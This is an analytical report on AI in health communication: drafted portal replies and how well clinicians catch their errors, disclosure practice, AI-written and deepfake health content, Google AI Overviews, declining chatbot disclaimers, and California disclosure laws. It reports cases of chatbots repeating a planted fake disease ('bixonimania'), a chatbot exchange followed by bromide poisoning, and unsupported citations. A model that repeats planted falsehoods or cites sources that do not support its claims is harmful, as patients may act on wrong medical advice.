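NYU's staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they used a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, a saving of 24 seconds. A doctor who uses one draft in five would lose all of that saving if she spent six seconds glancing at each of the other four. The NYU tool also wrote drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that got no reply.

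The largest study is *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), published in the autumn of 2026. Researchers at Columbia University's medical centre analysed 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. Turnaround time was 8.6% longer after the hospital introduced Epic's tool in December 2024, but 29.5% shorter for replies in which the clinician used a draft.

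These two results seem to conflict, which may be because clinicians choose which drafts to use. They probably pick those for simple questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway, so the 29.5% likely overstates the drafts' effect. The 8.6% increase is also hard to interpret, because other things may have changed at the hospital at the same time. Yesil suggests that the tool adds a supervision step without replacing old habits, which fits the longer reading times in San Diego and Groningen.

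The tool made no clear difference to how much work Columbia's clinicians did after hours. Clinicians who used a draft were 3.67 percentage points less likely to reply after hours when a patient asked about a test result during the day, but 4.52 points more likely when a message arrived outside clinic hours. Yesil thinks having a draft makes it easier to answer from home. Doctors who reply late in the evening may also be more tired when they check the draft, though the study didn't measure accuracy.

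In *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, Xi (2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how doctors edit AI drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so common. An LLM with better access to the appointment book might therefore save doctors a good deal of time, without anyone having to trust it more on medical questions.

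The Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) used 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians from 2020 to 2024. It estimated how much editing AI drafts would need but didn't observe clinicians using them. The drafts often missed clinical context. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). Adapting the LLM to how each physician writes improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

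That approach could save time, but patients could no longer spot a draft because it doesn't sound like their doctor.

Clinicians like the drafts for reasons besides saving time. In one study of 162 clinicians included in the systematic review, reading and writing times didn't change, but task load and work exhaustion scores fell. Editing a draft may simply be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, or it may be less tiring because it takes less thought, and patients would want to know which.

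### What hospitals tell patients

UC San Diego Health began using AI drafts in the spring of 2023 and has told patients about them from the start. When a doctor uses a draft, the software adds the line "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospital's AI committee debated whether it needed the line disclosing AI use. The arguments against it were that doctors already use other writing shortcuts without mentioning them, and that the mention of AI might worry patients. The committee decided to disclose because an AI-assisted reply may look unlike the doctor's usual messages. A patient who noticed this could start to doubt whether the doctor's replies were authentic, and lose trust in them as a doctor.

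This is partly a practical argument about getting caught, so it gets weaker as AI drafts become harder to recognise. The argument from honesty applies even if the patient would never find out.

The wording is better than Koko's but still vague. "Generated automatically" could describe an appointment reminder, and readers can't tell from it which part the software wrote. The claim about the doctor is more definite, and the hospital has less control over whether it is true.

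Adding the line whenever a doctor starts from a draft also gives odd results. In Groningen, 529 replies would have carried it, including the 302 that had less than a 10% match with the draft. But a doctor who read the draft, opened a blank reply and typed the same advice in her own words would send it without the line. The software can record which button she pressed but not how much the draft influenced her.

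Many hospitals don't tell patients when AI has helped write a reply. In a 2024 New York Times passage that Pinder quotes, Teddy Rosenbluth reported that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using Epic's tool. Officials at several of those systems acknowledged that they didn't disclose its use. Rosenbluth also reported that many patients who received the replies didn't know AI had helped write them.

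Individual doctors can also undo a hospital's policy. *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 physicians who used the tool at an academic health centre, where replies carried a disclaimer. One psychiatrist avoided using drafts or deleted the disclaimer for patients with "technology paranoia", so as not to worry them about messages that a doctor had already approved. This is understandable, but these patients may be the ones who would most object to AI.

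Some of the other physicians thought a disclaimer was enough, while others wanted patients to consent. The psychiatrist feared that patients would think from the disclaimer that a bot had replied with no doctor involved. Another physician worried about billing, because American clinics can charge for some messages that take more than five minutes of a clinician's time. A patient billed for a message that AI drafted may well feel cheated, even if the doctor spent those minutes checking it.

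By late 2026 the tool had spread much further, but hospitals still had no common practice on disclosure. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, 2025) said that hundreds of institutions had adopted it without clear guidelines, and asked professional organisations to write some. Duke chose its own wording after surveying patients. California now requires a notice on AI-written clinical messages but exempts those that a licensed clinician has reviewed, an exemption that would cover most portal replies. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, September 2026) reported a debate between a hospital executive, the head of a health company and a cardiologist from a US government research agency. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many hospitals disclose their use of AI.

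### What "reviewed by a clinician" guarantees

Most of the physicians interviewed had no ethical concerns about the tool as long as they controlled what was sent. One compared using it to signing off on a reply written by a nurse or trainee doctor. Hospitals that don't tell patients about the AI can use the same reasoning, since a reviewed draft is supposed to be as safe as a message the doctor wrote.

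Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation that they published in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI drafts, editing them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts had serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
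- no mention that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent care
- advice about a stomach bug for a child who had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the error in a draft about a child who could have died without treatment. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

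Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the message and left the error in. UC San Diego's line would have been true of those messages, because a doctor had reviewed and edited them, but they still contained the error.

The simulation was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would suffer. They also all worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. It seems likely that drafts make this sort of error more common, because a doctor who reads about a vomiting child and starts with a blank screen must think of a diagnosis, whereas the draft offers one that sounds reasonable. Showing this would require a trial in which half the doctors get no draft.

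More than a fifth of the drafts had a planted error. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors may be less alert to them. Biro and colleagues note that complacency grows as a tool becomes more reliable. A better LLM would then make fewer errors, but each one would be more likely to reach a patient. Patients would still be safer overall if the drop in errors outweighed the rise in the share that doctors miss.

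In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Chen and colleagues estimated how often unedited drafts would be dangerous. According to Mass General Brigham, they had GPT-4 generate 100 fictional patients with cancer, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions themselves, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's answers. They judged 58.3% of the drafts fit to send as they were. Unedited, 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk and another 0.6% could have led to death, usually because the draft didn't tell the patient to get care urgently.

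Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* found that the LLM mostly had its medical facts right but misjudged how urgent the situation was. This kind of error is hard to catch by checking facts, because every sentence in the draft may be true. Two of the four faulty drafts that the doctors in Biro's study mostly missed had the same kind of error.

The oncologists' edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies they had written unaided. The oncologists may have kept material because it was good, and the drafts did contain more explanation. But the researchers also saw signs of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If doctors are anchoring, a draft changes what they advise as well as how they word it, and a patient told that her doctor "reviewed" the message would not guess this.

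Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how many dangerous messages reach patients. Suppose clinicians send 1,000 replies and start 200 of them from drafts, as they might at NYU. If 7.7% of those drafts are dangerous, that is about 15 drafts, and if clinicians miss two-thirds of them, about ten reach patients. The real number is probably lower, because clinicians are likely to reject some of the worst drafts at the start, cancer patients ask riskier questions than most people do, and current LLMs are better than GPT-4. To decide whether the drafts make patients less safe, we would also need to know how many dangerous replies doctors write without AI.

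Hospitals may also be able to get better drafts than Epic's. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated Epic's draft replies to 51 messages lower than those from two systems that a hospital ran itself. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. The clinicians still had occasional concerns about the recommendations, so the researchers concluded that people need to review all such drafts.

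A doctor reviewing an AI draft can also miss a breach of privacy. In a study of messages from teenagers' accounts, included in the systematic review, fewer than 1% of drafts revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for. Parents often write from these accounts, so a doctor who checks only the medical advice could send a parent something the teenager had told the clinic in private.

At some hospitals, nurses and medical assistants use the tool, so the reviewer may not be a doctor. One physician in the interviews feared that overworked assistants "may just point and click", but a nurse who knows the patient may check a draft better than a busy doctor would.

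Hospitals could measure how well their doctors review AI drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used 146,681 sets of messages from Stanford, each with the patient's question, the LLM's draft and the clinician's final reply, so Stanford already has the kind of record that the accountability argument calls for. To learn whether doctors check drafts against the facts, a hospital could also log whether they opened the test result before replying. It could also plant errors in a few drafts and use software to stop those messages from reaching patients. The hospital could then tell patients how many errors its doctors catch, which would be more informative than saying that a reply was "reviewed".

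### What patients noticed

Studies of live use are mostly about clinicians, because hospital software records what they do with each draft but not whether patients read the message to the end, how they understood it, or whether they trusted the advice any less.

Only one of the seven live studies in the systematic review asked patients about the replies. In that study, five patient advisers read messages and replies, including some from actual use. For 76% of the replies, they couldn't tell whether a person or AI had written them. The advisers were reading other people's messages, so we don't know what the recipients thought. Cavalier's much larger survey at Duke used invented messages.

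None of the review's 23 studies randomly assigned patients in live care to receive a disclosure or not. The UC San Diego study used a form of random assignment, but to decide which physicians got the tool first.

UC San Diego has been labelling messages for more than three years, but comparing patients' reactions to labelled and unlabelled ones would not reliably show the label's effect, because doctors decide when to use a draft. If they use drafts for simple questions, the labelled messages will lead to fewer worried phone calls, whatever patients think of the label. And if some doctors delete the label for patients who would dislike it, as the psychiatrist did, the patients who still see it will seem more relaxed about AI than patients in general.

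A hospital that doesn't currently tell patients when AI drafts its replies could run a fairer test by adding a line that discloses this to a random half of those replies and preventing doctors from removing it. Researchers could then count how many patients in each group wrote back, phoned the clinic or missed the repeat blood test. They should also ask a sample of patients who they think wrote the message, because a label that nobody notices would appear harmless.

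## Online health material with a hidden or false author

The doctor in an online health video may not exist, or may be a real doctor who never gave the advice. A patient watching it may therefore have nobody to phone, whereas a patient whose doctor sends an AI-drafted reply can still phone that doctor.

### How much of it AI writes

Estimates for the web as a whole differ enormously. The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. For August, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Language can't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both teams also used the same detector, Open Pangram. The likeliest explanation is that only the second team corrected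 for the detector's mistakes, including the AI pages it missed. The simplest version of such a correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of AI pages caught − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it catches 90% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is about 10%, but if it catches only 40%, the true share is about 23%. The team's own model also used a second detector for English pages and separate error rates for different kinds of page.

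Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) gives a third figure. It reports that the company Graphite found AI had written about half of new English-language articles, and that this share has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite left out pages written before ChatGPT, so its figure is naturally higher.

None of these studies counted health pages separately. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) counted health articles separately in newspapers. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, ran it on herbal medicine paperbacks for *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written*. *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos* (Jones, Newman and colleagues, 2025) examined video lessons in biochemistry and cell biology. The marketing agency Hallam studied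 TikTok, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*. The South Korean news site inews24 reported in October 2026 on a public health agency's check of YouTube.

| Source | What it covered | Who or what identified AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles about health, summer 2025 | Detector | 11.7% |
| Originality.ai | 558 herbal remedy books published in 2025 | The company's own detector | 82% |
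| Jones and colleagues | 1,082 teaching videos, early 2025 | Reviewers | 5.3% |
| EMARKETER, on Hallam | Top 50 TikTok videos for each health search, 2026 | Hallam | 40% |
| inews24 | 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on health in old age, April 2026 | Public health agency | 42% |

The newspaper figure is probably the most reliable, because in an outside test the detector wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human text. False alarms could therefore account for very little of the 11.7% rate for health articles, which is slightly higher than the 9.1% rate across all subjects. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, so Spanish-speaking patients may read considerably more AI text than English-speaking patients. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

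The book figure is much less reliable. Originality.ai scanned previews, not whole books, and included only paperbacks with an average of at least four stars. It didn't test any herbal books from before ChatGPT, which would have shown how often its detector mistakes the genre's usual talk of "ancient wisdom" for AI writing. The company also profits if people worry about AI-written books. But even if the detector had wrongly flagged a fifth of the books people wrote, AI would still have written more than three-quarters of the sample.

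The company also advises readers to be suspicious of authors with names like Juniper Rosewell, but its own figures don't support this. It flagged 76% of the authors with nature-themed names, slightly below the rate for all the books.

The video figures are hard to compare because the studies counted different things. Jones and colleagues counted only AI videos that nobody seemed to have made with any care, searched for topics that medical students find hard, and did so a year before the other two studies. Hallam included AI-assisted videos, which could include a real doctor's video with AI visual effects. Its results also varied by search term. IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese report of the study, gives 84% for "health tips". Neither report explains how Hallam recognised AI. TikTok replied that a marketing agency with commercial interests had done the research and that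 the results don't reflect what is on the platform.

### Invented doctors and stolen faces

Some false medical authors are invented, with a generated face and a made-up career. Others are real doctors whose faces and voices someone has copied with AI to make a *deepfake*.

Fake authors are easy to produce in large numbers. In the Korean sample, 24 of the 42 AI videos showed fake doctors or other fake experts, while only six of the 100 videos featured a real one. Some of the fake experts claimed to have treated patients. After a member of parliament raised the matter, Google's Korean office reviewed 100 videos, closed ten channels, removed 31 videos and added missing AI labels to 13. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, identifies 232 Facebook accounts that post AI-made health advice, including the claim that "fruit can starve cancer". Together the accounts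 have 81.5 million followers, counting people once for each account they follow.

Many of these accounts sell something. 澎湃新闻's *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026) describes "Sofía Salud en Casa", an Instagram health adviser account with over 240,000 followers that recommends remedies such as putting onion slices on the soles of the feet to draw out toxins. Spain's public broadcaster found that AI had generated the account's photos, videos and voice. The account offered followers an e-book at half price for 48 hours, but the price was always €12.99. Two other invented advisers posted much the same material, and one had a website selling the same e-book.

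Books can have false authors too. *The Natural Healing Handbook* by "Luna Filby" was Amazon's bestselling herbal remedies title for most of the summer of 2025. Originality.ai found no trace of Filby, the organisation she said she had founded, or the four experts who praised the book. It had 518 reviews averaging 4.7 stars, and only one reviewer guessed that AI had written it. Another, who had bought it for help with blood sugar, complained that the recipe's instructions used different ingredients from the ones it listed. An earlier investigation by 404 Media found guides to wild mushrooms by an "Edwin J. Smith", who also left no trace elsewhere. A mistake in such a guide could lead a reader to eat a poisonous species.

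According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, Amazon said it has guidelines on which books people may sell, looks for violations whether or not AI was involved, and removes books that break the rules. This policy is reasonable for dangerous recipes, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether the herbalist exists.

Deepfakes of real doctors are harder to catch, because anyone who looks up the name will find a genuine expert. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes fake videos of a Professor Taylor-Robinson discussing the menopause, which isn't his field. Their makers used footage of him appearing before a parliamentary committee. *Investigation reveals AI deepfake doctors spreading misinformation and endorsing supplements* (Boucher, 2025) reports that the videos sent viewers to a supplement seller. TikTok first said the videos didn't break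 its rules, then removed them. Science Feedback, another fact-checking group, identified a weight-loss doctor and two orthopaedic surgeons in similar videos. Most of these carried no AI label, although TikTok requires one.

Doctors have mainly reported lost money and confusion. In *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026), Canadian physicians warn that such adverts are cheating patients out of money and that there is still no clear way to get them taken down. IT之家 quotes the national medical director of England's health service as saying that many clinicians were seeing patients made anxious by advice invented for clicks. Some commenters on Sofía's videos had tried her remedies.

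Nobody seems to have counted physical injuries, so they could be rare or common. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from a drug leads to official reports and a doctor's bad advice leaves a note in the patient's chart, but AI advice usually leaves no record outside the platform. They describe a man of 60 who asked ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only days later and never found out exactly what it had written. The man knew he had used AI, but someone who got the same idea from a video might never mention the video, or might tell the hospital that a doctor had recommended the switch.

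### AI summaries in search results

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have no human author. In the largest audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from a set that OpenAI had built to test chatbots. Physicians had listed what a good answer to each question should contain and, for many questions, which errors it should avoid.

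For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these Overviews contained at least one such claim. One error on the physicians' lists was advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. The remaining Overviews had no such claim to check for, so 22.2% is not the error rate for all Overviews. That rate would be about 13% if the remaining Overviews contained no errors, so it is probably somewhat higher.

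The results were better in emergencies, where the Overview conveyed the right urgency 94.9% of the time. Most of the lost marks for accuracy were for omissions, and an Overview that omits a caution can look sound to a patient who doesn't know the caution exists.

GPT-4.1, an LLM, marked the answers against the physicians' lists. In a check on other answers, it agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the marking, but it also reflects how often doctors disagree. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, but the main results held for shorter questions.

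After correcting for errors made by the software that checked the citations, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the linked pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A fifth of all statements made a factual claim with no citation. In one Overview, the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head did not appear on any of the linked pages. Overviews for the riskiest questions were the most likely to have no sources (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the least risky).

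Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the others, and those without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible reason is that the model writes an answer mostly from what it learned in training, and the system then finds pages that seem to match. The researchers couldn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the links don't show where the advice came from.

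In an earlier audit of 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared each Overview with the featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from a single website and displays on the same page. When both appeared, they were inconsistent 33% of the time. This doesn't show which one was wrong, but they can't both be good advice if, for example, one describes a food as safe during pregnancy and the other advises against it.

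Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to either audit. The emergency results support the company's earlier statement that Overviews include advice on when to consult an expert. But Hu and colleagues found medical cautions of any kind in just 11% of the Overviews about pregnancy and babies.

### The disappearing disclaimer

Chatbots used to say fairly often that they weren't doctors. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that included such a disclaimer.

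| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average is due to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which attached a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers, so the decline was less steady than it appears from the yearly figures. But the low 2025 figure is hard to doubt, because none of the four models from that year attached disclaimers to more than about 2% of answers. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest on questions about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%), where a patient could easily act on a wrong answer within minutes.

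For medical images, the paper reports a similar fall, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the paper's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which would put a simple average of the four 2025 models at about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", as disclaimers. They did not count suggestions to see a doctor, so an answer recorded as having no disclaimer could still have advised the patient to see one. They also tested the models through the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's website. No later audit appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

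The models that read images more accurately also tended to include fewer disclaimers. The researchers see this as a danger, since even an accurate model makes mistakes. Including fewer could also be sensible, because the evidence that general warnings help is weak. Readers can at least learn from a disclaimer that no clinician wrote the answer, but not if somebody copies the answer onto a website without the disclaimer.

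### How one claim comes to look like several

A false claim without a source can spread until it seems well established. Suppose the patient with the raised liver enzyme is wondering whether to stop her statin.

1. A website publishes an AI-written article with no author, which wrongly advises people to stop taking statins as soon as any liver test is high.
2. The owner of another website asks a chatbot for an article on statins. The chatbot searches the web, finds the first article and repeats its advice, and the owner publishes the result without checking it.
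3. A search engine's AI summary draws on both articles and links to them.
4. A company later trains a new model on text from the web, including both articles. The model can then give the same advice without searching for anything or naming a source.

The patient now finds two articles, a search summary and a chatbot that all agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their conclusions separately. If each source is right with probability *p* about a yes-or-no question, and she had no idea of the answer beforehand, then

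odds that the advice is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))ⁿ

where *n* is the number of independent sources that agree. With sources that are right 80% of the time, one gives odds of 4 to 1. Four independent ones would give 256 to 1, or better than 99%. But if three of the four merely copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1, and she has no way to see this unless the pages show where the advice came from.

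A researcher has shown that the second of these steps can happen. In the spring of 2024, she uploaded two fake papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition she had invented. The supposed author had an AI-generated portrait and worked at the nonexistent Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real, according to The Slop News, a small website relaying a report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini advised people to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* emphasises how obvious the hoax was.

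*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the fake papers as genuine in an article for the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted it. Before then, anyone who doubted a chatbot's answer about the disease could have found a peer-reviewed source for it.

The speed suggests that the chatbots found the papers by searching the web, since companies usually take months to train a new model. The case is limited as evidence because a person planted the false claim, and the word was new, so no genuine articles contradicted it. A false claim about statins would compete with thousands of sound pages. Circular confirmation is therefore probably a greater danger for rare diseases, new drugs and obscure supplements than for common questions.

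There is less direct evidence about training. Visokay and colleagues note that the public web is the largest source of text for training language models, so newer models increasingly learn from what older ones wrote. DeVerna and colleagues add that people can exploit this by publishing false claims for models to learn from. Journals offer only partial protection, because *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found a growing amount of apparently AI-written text in them too. But AI-written text isn't necessarily false, and nobody seems to have measured how many medical errors have spread from one model to the next.

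Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more than ordinary search results did, and cited government and academic sites less. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Healthline carries some AI-generated articles. An AI search summary may therefore paraphrase text that another AI model wrote, even when it links to a familiar publisher.

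### Whether knowing the author would help

People also produce plenty of bad health information. In *Accuracy, potential harm, weight stigma, and commercial influence in short-form social media*, reviewers assessed 194 short videos about obesity drugs and rated only 23.4% of the TikTok videos and 39.0% of the YouTube videos clinically accurate. Some of these videos may have been made with AI, but a video from a real doctor isn't necessarily good either. In *The quality and reliability of short videos about depression on TikTok (Douyin)*, health professionals had posted 62% of the 121 videos, yet the typical video scored only 2 out of 5 for overall quality.

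AI text is often right. In the blinded comparisons, evaluators usually preferred chatbots' answers to doctors', and most AI Overviews in the September audit contained none of the errors that physicians had listed. Other tests had worse results. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) describes one of them. A patient who trusted all advice written by people and none written by AI would miss a lot of good advice and still follow a lot of bad advice.

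The newspaper study is the best evidence that authorship matters. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles their detector labelled AI-generated, about eight times the rate for human-written ones. The articles covered all subjects, not only health. One explanation is that newspapers with few staff rely on AI and also have nobody to check what it writes. If so, the lack of editing contributes as much to the problem as the model does, and an AI draft checked by a specialist wouldn't carry the same risk.

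Jones and colleagues define AI material as "slop" if nobody took care over it or has a stake in whether it is right, even if it happens to be accurate. Readers often can't tell whether AI wrote a page, but they can sometimes find out whether anyone takes responsibility for it.

### What a reader can check instead

The usual advice is to look for a named author or reviewer, references and a date, but an LLM can supply all of these in seconds. Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages behind each Overview for such markers. Overviews were very slightly less accurate when their pages scored higher on authorship, references, dates and disclosure of funding (a correlation of −0.05). They were slightly more accurate when their pages scored higher on a second scale, which gave credit for a qualified author or a government or academic publisher (0.10). These tiny correlations concern the accuracy of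 Google's summaries, not of the pages themselves, but they give little reason to trust a page just because it displays a name and a date.

The markers are more useful if the reader follows them up, for example by confirming on a medical register or hospital website that a named reviewer exists and works in that field. That check would have exposed "Luna Filby", but not the impersonation of Professor Taylor-Robinson, who is a real person. For a video, the reader also needs to check that the doctor's own website or employer links to the account.

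A reference helps if a reader opens it and finds the claim there, but with AI Overviews she would not find it about four times in ten. If several pages agree, she can check whether they all cite the same study or cite nothing. A date matters most on topics where guidance changes, such as new drugs, and least for something like how to rinse an eye. A page that sells the remedy it recommends deserves suspicion whether a person or an AI wrote it.

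All this takes time that a worried patient may not have. For her statin question, it would be quicker to start with a page from a national health service or a large hospital, where AI-written text is still rare and an institution is responsible for mistakes. Even that page won't reflect her other drugs or earlier test results, so she should ask her doctor or pharmacist before she stops taking the tablets.

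## Laws and professional rules on disclosure

If a California doctor reviews an AI-drafted message before sending it, state law doesn't require a notice about the AI. Texas may require one even if the doctor carefully reviews the draft, and the European Union's rules rarely cover private messages. American patients depend on state law for these notices because Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counted over 280 state bills affecting health AI in the first half of 2026, and 33 became law in 22 states.

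### California's rule for clinical messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) took effect in January 2025. When hospitals, other health facilities, clinics or doctors' offices use generative AI to write or speak to a patient about her clinical information, the law requires them to tell her that AI generated the communication and explain how to reach a person.

Clinical information means anything about the patient's health status, so the message about the statin counts. It excludes administrative matters such as billing and scheduling, including appointment reminders. But a message that brings an appointment forward because of an abnormal test would presumably count, since it reveals something about her health.

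The position of the notice depends on the medium.

| Communication | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Letter, email or other single message | Prominently at the beginning |
| Continuous online chat | On display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and again at the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

A notice at the top of a message should reach more patients than the label in Duke's experiment, which was at the bottom.

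The duty to tell patients how to reach a person is separate from the duty to notify them that AI was used. Judy Wang, in *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, expects it to help patients avoid "doom loops" of automated replies. The contact can be any appropriate employee, so a receptionist's phone number would be enough.

Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. The reviewer doesn't have to be the doctor who signs it. A nurse qualifies, but an unlicensed medical assistant doesn't. AB 3030 doesn't define "read and reviewed". Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, tell clinics that the reviewer must document the review and any changes. That would be good practice, but the law as enacted doesn't require any record of the review.

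AB 3030 also doesn't cover AI companies or publishers, so it doesn't protect someone who asks a chatbot about her liver test at home or reads about it on an AI-written website.

### Why reviewed messages are exempt

Earlier drafts of the bill didn't include the exemption. The April 2024 version would have required even reviewed messages to carry a notice that AI had generated the text and a human had reviewed it. *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains why. LLMs can invent facts, and the committee gave the hypothetical example of one telling an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets. It reasoned that patients who knew about the AI could apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism". Pluribus News quotes a broader reason that the bill's author, Lisa Calderon, gave at a hearing that month: "patients should be aware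 of who they are communicating with".

Legislators added the exemption in June. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists it among the amendments but gives no reason for it.

The best argument for the exemption is probably that it encourages hospitals to check AI-written messages. A hospital that dislikes the notice can leave it out only if a licensed person reads each message, whereas the April version would have required a notice either way. The exemption also spares doctors from putting an AI notice on a message they have almost entirely rewritten.

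But a quick look may be enough to avoid the notice, and it takes much less work than a careful check. An article on LexBlog urges clinics not to let review become a "rubber stamp" and mentions the concern that the exemption could give patients a "false sense of security". The simulation in which doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts suggests this concern is justified. Mia Bonta, who wrote a 2026 California bill on clinical AI, has since argued that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea", according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a biased model.

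AB 3030 requires a notice on the screen throughout a chat with a clinic's bot, where patients already have several clues that they are talking to a machine. Messages that end with a doctor's name offer no such clues, and patients most expect a human to have written them, but the exemption removes the notice there.

Whether this exemption is a flaw depends on the notice's purpose. If it is meant to make patients sceptical of unchecked advice, a message that someone has properly checked doesn't need one. But if it is meant to tell patients who they are communicating with, as Calderon said they should know, the exemption defeats that purpose for most portal replies. A defender could answer that doctors adopt a message as their own by reviewing it, though this argument is more convincing for medical advice than for expressions of sympathy.

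The April wording seems better for drafts that doctors send largely unchanged. UC San Diego Health already puts a similar line on its reviewed messages, so adding one is practical, although such a line can't show how careful the review was.

### Software that poses as a clinician

California's AB 489, which the governor signed in October 2025, bans any term in an AI system's advertising or functions that implies a licensed person, such as a doctor or nurse, is providing its care or advice (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek court orders to stop it.

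A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Lee" would clearly break this rule. The "AI nurse" in Landrum's experiment is a harder case, because the name includes a licensed profession but also shows that no person is involved. AB 489 could also apply to some of the invented doctors in online videos, but a California board would struggle to find an anonymous account holder abroad.

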